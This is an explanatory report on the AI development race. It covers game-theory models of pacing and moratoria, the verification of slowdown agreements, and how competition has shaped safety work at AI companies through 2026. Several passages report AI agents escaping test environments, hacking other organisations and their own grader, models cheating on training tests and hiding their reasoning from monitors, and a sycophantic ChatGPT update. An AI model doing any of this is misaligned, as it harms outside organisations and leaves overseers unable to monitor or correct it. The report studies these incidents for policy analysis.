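In general, the two limits are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the full speed of AI development, α is how much a firm's own development adds to its profit growth, and β is how much its rival's development subtracts from it. If safety research advanced three-quarters as fast as AI can, the limits would fall to 2.5% and 10%. Faster safety research therefore encourages pacing, because firms give up less speed by waiting for it.

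These results apply to firms that respond only to the current positions of both firms and of safety. In the bottom row, the firms could not both keep racing regardless, because a leader would gain by slowing down. In the top row, the firms race because they earn more that way, even after accounting for the danger to themselves. Trust between them would not help the public, whose losses Fudenberg and Koh leave out of the firms' calculations. Firms that cared about those losses would pace at lower hazards.

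Pacing also depends on the firms' starting positions. If the hazard is 10% a year and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year, two equally advanced firms will pause for up to about 3.2 years to let safety catch up. If catching up would take longer, they race. A firm that is ahead may also have to wait for its rival to draw level before they can pace together, and a company that values its lead may be reluctant to do that.

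### Why hidden models make pacing harder

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models to themselves for a fixed period before releasing them. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival can respond. With the figures above, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 10% a year if models stay hidden for no more than 3.3 years. At 6% a year, the limit is eight months. Above 20%, the danger is high enough to sustain pacing however long the delay.

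An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR as a possible model. In their version with hidden models, though, AI becomes dangerous only on release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Evaluators might therefore help prevent accidents as well as detect cheating.

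### A moratorium between two countries

The same reasoning can apply to governments. Roussel and colleagues published a two-country model in May 2026. In that model, evenly matched countries in a winner-take-all contest face a coordination problem if a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds, which makes a pause easier. More uncertainty also makes a pause easier, because a country that races is less sure of winning. Doubling the uncertainty in the winner-take-all case lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as being about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it measures how much luck affects who wins.

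The frontrunner's lead can help or hurt. The table assumes a winner-take-all contest in which a catastrophe is either 2 or 5 times as bad as a safe win is good.

| Frontrunner's margin | Its chance of winning if both do the same | Catastrophe 2 times as bad | Catastrophe 5 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | 73% | Both race | Both pause |
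| 0.2 | 88% | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |

In the bottom row, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If both countries pause, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.12. Racing raises its chance to 38% but adds a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Its expected payoff is then 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or 0.21, so it races. The frontrunner can expect 0.51 if it still pauses and 0.45 if it races too, so it prefers to pause and accept a larger chance of losing.

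If a catastrophe is five times as bad, the frontrunner will pause no matter what the laggard does. The laggard no longer thinks a better chance of winning is worth the danger, so it pauses too. A clear lead can therefore make a moratorium more stable, but only if both countries fear a catastrophe enough.

Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern about AI has spread, but it does not show that officials consider losing control several times as bad as winning would be good, which the model requires. Their examples also include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025.

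### Which information helps

Knowing rivals' capabilities usually raised the risk in the 2013 race model, but seeing a rival's actions usually supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. These findings are compatible because the models differ in what competitors learn about each other and whether they can respond to each other's choices. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can see that its rival has slowed down and do the same, or see that it has sped up and retaliate.

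An inspector could, in principle, avoid disclosing harmful information by reporting whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace but not how good its best model was. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that would read a company's code and report only possible violations. Rivals could still infer something about a company's capabilities from its chips, its spending and the models it sells. Choosing what to disclose would also do little good if nobody trusted the inspector.

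### What inspectors could find

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for tools to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). Companies in one country could start with methods from other industries. Scher notes that inspectors have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and proposes similar auditors for AI developers. Several employees from different departments could also sign regular statements that no forbidden research was under way. Another method is to reward whistleblowers, as America's financial regulator does. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

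Countries would have to search for undeclared projects. Chips are the easiest part of AI development to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites can reliably detect a data centre equivalent to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly from its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can look like a hospital or a hotel from above, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10,000-chip estimate rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if their builders deliberately conceal them.

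Even the smaller of these secret sites, with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their full speed, could perform about 10²⁶ calculations in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that cap the calculations in a training run. The smaller site could break the two stricter caps, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, but not the 10²⁷ cap in the other two. A site with 100,000 chips could break all four.

New chips are easier to control than existing ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the about 20 million chips that already exist, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

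Research is even harder to police. According to Scher, about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two well-known AI models came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. It would also need people with rare skills, who might talk. The need for such people will shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

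### How much detection is enough

An agreement needs only enough inspection to make cheating unattractive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that races in secret gets 3.2 if it succeeds, while the country that waited gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, its rival starts racing again and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as if both pause.

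At that level of inspection, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. That level might be adequate in economic terms, but few governments would rely on it for their security.

Inspectors also have less and less time to find a secret project. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so after two years a secret project could catch up in less than six months. Faster inspection costs more, and in Gan's example the cost exceeds the benefit after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A closer race would be harder to end. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the original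 cost.

These dates come from payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. He also considers a much more dangerous scenario, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both sides race. In that scenario, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race, so its threat to race isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, when racing would be safe enough. Greater shared danger gives rivals more reason to cooperate, but it can also leave them with no credible way to punish cheating unless they are prepared to use another means, such as sabotage.

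### The sceptics' case

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner calling hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Roussel and colleagues cite a critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He may well be right about stopping alone, but that doesn't settle whether both countries would keep an agreement that each could check.

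A more difficult objection comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Gan cites. They argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a new model might also learn how to copy or attack it. Gan counts only the money and effort inspection takes, so his dates are probably too optimistic for countries that fear spying.

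Sceptics can also point out that verification gets harder with time. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous AI, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. An agreement that banned large training runs but allowed research to continue would eventually become impossible to enforce. Scher therefore wants to restrict research too, and offers what he calls a speculative guess that a ban would cut it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. A government that distrusted its rival would worry most about the research that continued.

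Rivals do sometimes cooperate under these conditions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles while each suspected the other of cheating. But missiles were large, satellites could count their silos, and a few hidden ones would not have decided a war. The belief that a small lead in AI is enough to win everything makes a race most dangerous. It also makes an agreement to end the race hardest to trust, because if the belief were true, a single hidden project could be decisive.

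## What competition has done to safety work at AI companies

Models of the race predict that rivals will cut safety work to finish sooner. It is hard to check whether AI companies do this, because nobody can observe how carefully OpenAI would have worked if Google and Anthropic did not exist. The firmest evidence is what companies publish about themselves. Employees' accounts are more revealing, but most are anonymous. Outsiders usually have to infer that competition caused a particular decision, though executives have occasionally said so.

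### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Leading AI companies publish safety policies that list dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards the company will put in place first. Several companies have reserved the right to relax these safeguards if competitors are less careful.

| Policy | What rivals would have to do | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Reach a dangerous level of ability, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and urging the US government to act |
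| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Treat some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, after confirming that the risk has changed and announcing the adjustment |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Carry on developing | Carry on too, unless it leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |

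OpenAI added its clause when it revised its Preparedness Framework, and promised that any adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A reasonable argument for such a clause is that once one company has released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second such model adds less danger. But the clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions have been met.

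Anthropic's change went further. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is unusually direct evidence, since an executive cited competition as a reason for weakening a promise. Anthropic had other reasons too, including the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities and the lack of federal regulation. In return, it promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

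### Testing time, staff and computing power

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, eight people told the Financial Times that the company was now giving some testers only days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible, and testers also know more about each new model because it resembles the last one. But even automated tests may not find in a week what previously took two months.

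The Washington Post reported a similar case in 2024. OpenAI's staff had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week, and the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It announced the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that rivalry set the deadline.

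OpenAI itself documented another lapse. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but its scores were good and users in a trial liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. Partly in response to users' complaints, it began withdrawing the update three days later, and it admitted that it had made the wrong call.

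Other companies have been slow to publish their safety results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before its safety document, and xAI took more than a month to publish one for Grok 4. A late document prevents outsiders from checking a company's tests while the model is new, but it doesn't mean the company skipped them.

Figures on safety spending are scarce. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would average about 5% of its total over the period. Fortune magazine reported in 2024 that the team never received its share and that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team that May. Kokotajlo, who had recently left the company, estimated that its staff working on the long-term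 risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16, in a company with well over 1,000 employees. His estimate excludes safety staff who worked on current products.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he gives no number. Even a published percentage would be hard to compare, because teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

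### What employees reported in 2026

According to Basu, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns and that its leaders had dismissed them. The warnings came months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. The sequence reflects badly on OpenAI, but it doesn't show that acting on the warnings would have prevented the attacks, or that executives dismissed the concerns because of competition. Two other companies have disclosed similar incidents: four at Anthropic, in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and one at Meta, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

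The most serious account came two months later in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to control. Some sources thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

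The sources described two technical problems. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Researchers have also relied on monitoring models by reading the step-by-step reasoning they write before answering, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version.

Employees with direct knowledge told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. Two dozen sources cannot show how common this view is among thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The sources' descriptions of the models deserve more weight than their predictions about executives, because they had seen the test results. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back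 even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Keeping a dangerous model off the market is a form of restraint, but it would do little to slow a race to superintelligence, because the company can still use the model to write code and design its successor. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson said.

### When companies held back

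Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google then declared an internal emergency, and the New York Times reported that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first and delayed the race by a few months at most, which shows how little one company's restraint can achieve when a rival has nearly the same technology.

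In later cases, companies' motives are more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials were worried about misuse, but they also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. If they were right, Anthropic gave up less by restricting access than it would have if it could have met the demand.

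That summer, the American government also restricted Anthropic's Fable model after its release in June, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. After its agents escaped, OpenAI said it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as quoted in MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). It also delayed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports, though it kept seeking private money.

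These cases show that companies do give up time and sales for safety, particularly after a visible accident or when officials intervene. This rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which competition eliminates all caution. It is unclear how much companies give up. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

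### Which accidents the market punishes

Safety can also be good for business. A bank will not keep paying for a model that deletes its records, so a company that prevents such errors gains customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains why this commercial pressure weakens for catastrophes. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

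Trout separates accidents that harm customers from those that harm third parties. Customers can avoid a product they know is dangerous or pay less for it. Third parties buy nothing, so they have to rely on the law to make a company consider them. His hypothetical example of a catastrophic accident to third parties is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The 2026 break-outs did much less harm, but their victims were also organisations that had not asked for the model's services.

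Legal liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and halves a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. It prevents $50 billion of expected harm, so society should want it. But a company worth $1.4 trillion can lose only that much, so the precaution saves it 0.5% of $1.4 trillion, or $7 billion, and the company is better off not buying it. If the damage were $1 trillion, less than the company is worth, the expected saving would be $5 billion for both the company and society, and neither should want the precaution.

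Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the company had to insure against the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $100 billion without the precaution and $50 billion with it, so the $10 billion precaution would save it money. Trout cites evidence from environmental accidents that companies with too few assets take less care, and that compulsory insurance can improve their behaviour. Insurers, who have little interest in which of their customers wins the race, can also pay for safety research that no competitor wants to fund alone, as American car insurers do with crash tests.

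No insurer could pay $10 trillion, though. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, hold less than $1 trillion in capital between them, and no one could collect a payout after human extinction. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary policies. Trout doubts that the right kind of insurance will arise without government action, and proposes a specialist insurer for the few leading developers, ideally one they own jointly.

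Competition can leave a company with less money for safety research, which costs roughly the same however many customers the company has. If the company publishes its results, rivals benefit for free. Fear of bankruptcy can make a company more careful if it mainly fears an expensive accident, or less careful if it mainly fears running out of money. Studies that Trout cites found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with thin profits. But research on whether competition increases pollution, the closest parallel to harm to third parties, has produced conflicting results.

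Lawsuits seem to influence how companies handle harm to their users. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. By November 2026 AI companies were also facing lawsuits over loss of control, according to the Center for AI Safety. Amodei wants to preserve companies' liability for harm but does not think it is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees that liability alone does not give companies the right incentives.

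### Experiments and role-play

Unlike the history of a few companies, experiments can show how people behave in a race under controlled conditions. Besides race games like Fernández Domingos and Han's, economists have run many simpler contests in which players spend money to improve their chance of winning a prize. Roman Sheremeta reviewed 30 such experiments in 2013 and found that players typically spent 72% more than the Nash equilibrium amount.

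In the standard contest, two players compete for a prize of 100, and each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. At equilibrium each spends 25, so together they net 50. If each spends 72% more, they spend 86 in total and net 14. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, more than 40% of participants spent money to win a prize worth nothing. Some people apparently value winning for its own sake, so models that count only the prize may underestimate how hard people will race. However, these participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and their spending endangered nobody. Executives might be more careful because they have lawyers and a board, or they might have taken the job because they love to win.

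Role-play exercises are more realistic and less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies over several simulated years, choosing policies and research projects while facilitators decide what follows. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes patterns from 43 games. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The AI Futures Project also ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*.

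The facilitators of Intelligence Rising relied on their own observations and did not compare games with and without a race. The designers also decide how fast AI improves and how dangerous it becomes, and players may race because the game rewards racing. The exercises can reveal moves that a mathematical model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's work or breaking a treaty, but they cannot show how likely real governments are to make them.

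### Attempts to change the incentives in 2026

Amodei and Hassabis spoke in favour of a joint slowdown at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Amodei thought the two of them could reach an understanding, but that an enforceable agreement with China would be much harder. In an essay the same month, he called the idea of stopping AI or slowing it substantially "fundamentally untenable".

By June, Amodei's position had changed. Anthropic proposed that the industry slow down together, and he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In August, the leading companies accepted a voluntary framework that let officials review their most advanced models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so the public could not see which models it covered, according to Fortune's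 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). His reasons for a slowdown included AI's growing role in its own development and the OpenAI break-out. In the break-out, a group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

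He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company with the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
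3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself immediately to the evaluators, but not to any particular speed. This fits its February policy, which made unilateral delay the exception.

Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies soon backed a slowdown. According to Mills, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". In November, Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits.

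One critic, Karpf, pointed out that Amodei wanted to slow the race while his company, Anthropic, was winning it. Another, Mowshowitz, discussed Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices press others to match them. As evidence, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies usually then become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz accepts that this works, but argues that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence and that its own standards are still far too low. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the leading company has the most influence over others' safety practices but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

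Antitrust law was another obstacle, because competitors that agree to produce less or improve their products more slowly can look like a cartel. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of development with rivals. A limit imposed by law would avoid most of that risk, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

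The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Mascellino lists four layers of control that companies should establish:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

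The first layer includes ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The accord sets no penalties or limit on speed, so in Gan's model its audits would reduce the danger much less than a common pace would.

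Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord's value depends on details it leaves open, such as whether auditors can publish their findings and whether a company can replace an auditor it dislikes. A board committee that receives an alarming report still has to decide whether to hold back a product while competitors sell theirs.

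On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had signed the White House accord. Sharing alerts could still help, because a company that learns how a rival's agents escaped can check its own defences.

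Later in November, Amodei proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and broader rules on pacing. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. The two proposals on speed address the incentive that the Accord and the Paris Call do not, but Congress has not passed them.

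### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some researchers think that people who warn about a race help to start it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers. Race rhetoric can make cooperation and careful debate harder even if nobody is racing. It can provoke an actual race, in which developers cut corners. And somebody might win the race and abuse the power it gave them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended presenting AI as a shared opportunity that calls for cooperation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the supposed contest with China to reach superintelligence first was largely an American story.

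The history of the companies gives this argument some support. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would probably develop advanced AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be "good for someone other than google to do it first". They founded OpenAI later that year. Some of its staff left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic, largely because of disagreements over how to develop AI safely. Fear that the wrong company would win helped to create at least one competitor, and arguably two. The Manhattan Project also began partly from fear of a rival, in that case a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project on moral grounds after learning this.

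But rhetoric alone does not explain the competition. Google reacted to ChatGPT because millions of people were using it, and investors would still want a share of the AI market if nobody had ever mentioned superintelligence. After Amodei's September 2026 essay, several of the most prominent competitors publicly asked for a slower pace, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a more capable model within ten weeks of the essay. The releases suggest that competition does not depend only on what executives say, but they are not conclusive evidence, because the models were probably well advanced before the essay appeared.

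Talk of an AI race may influence governments more than companies. A company can follow its competitors' products and prices weekly, but officials must judge the intentions of foreign laboratories they cannot visit, partly from what American companies tell them. Those companies benefit if officials conclude that regulation would help China. Even so, talk of a race has not ruled out cooperation. In September 2026 the United States and China began a dialogue on AI, and the White House announced a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.
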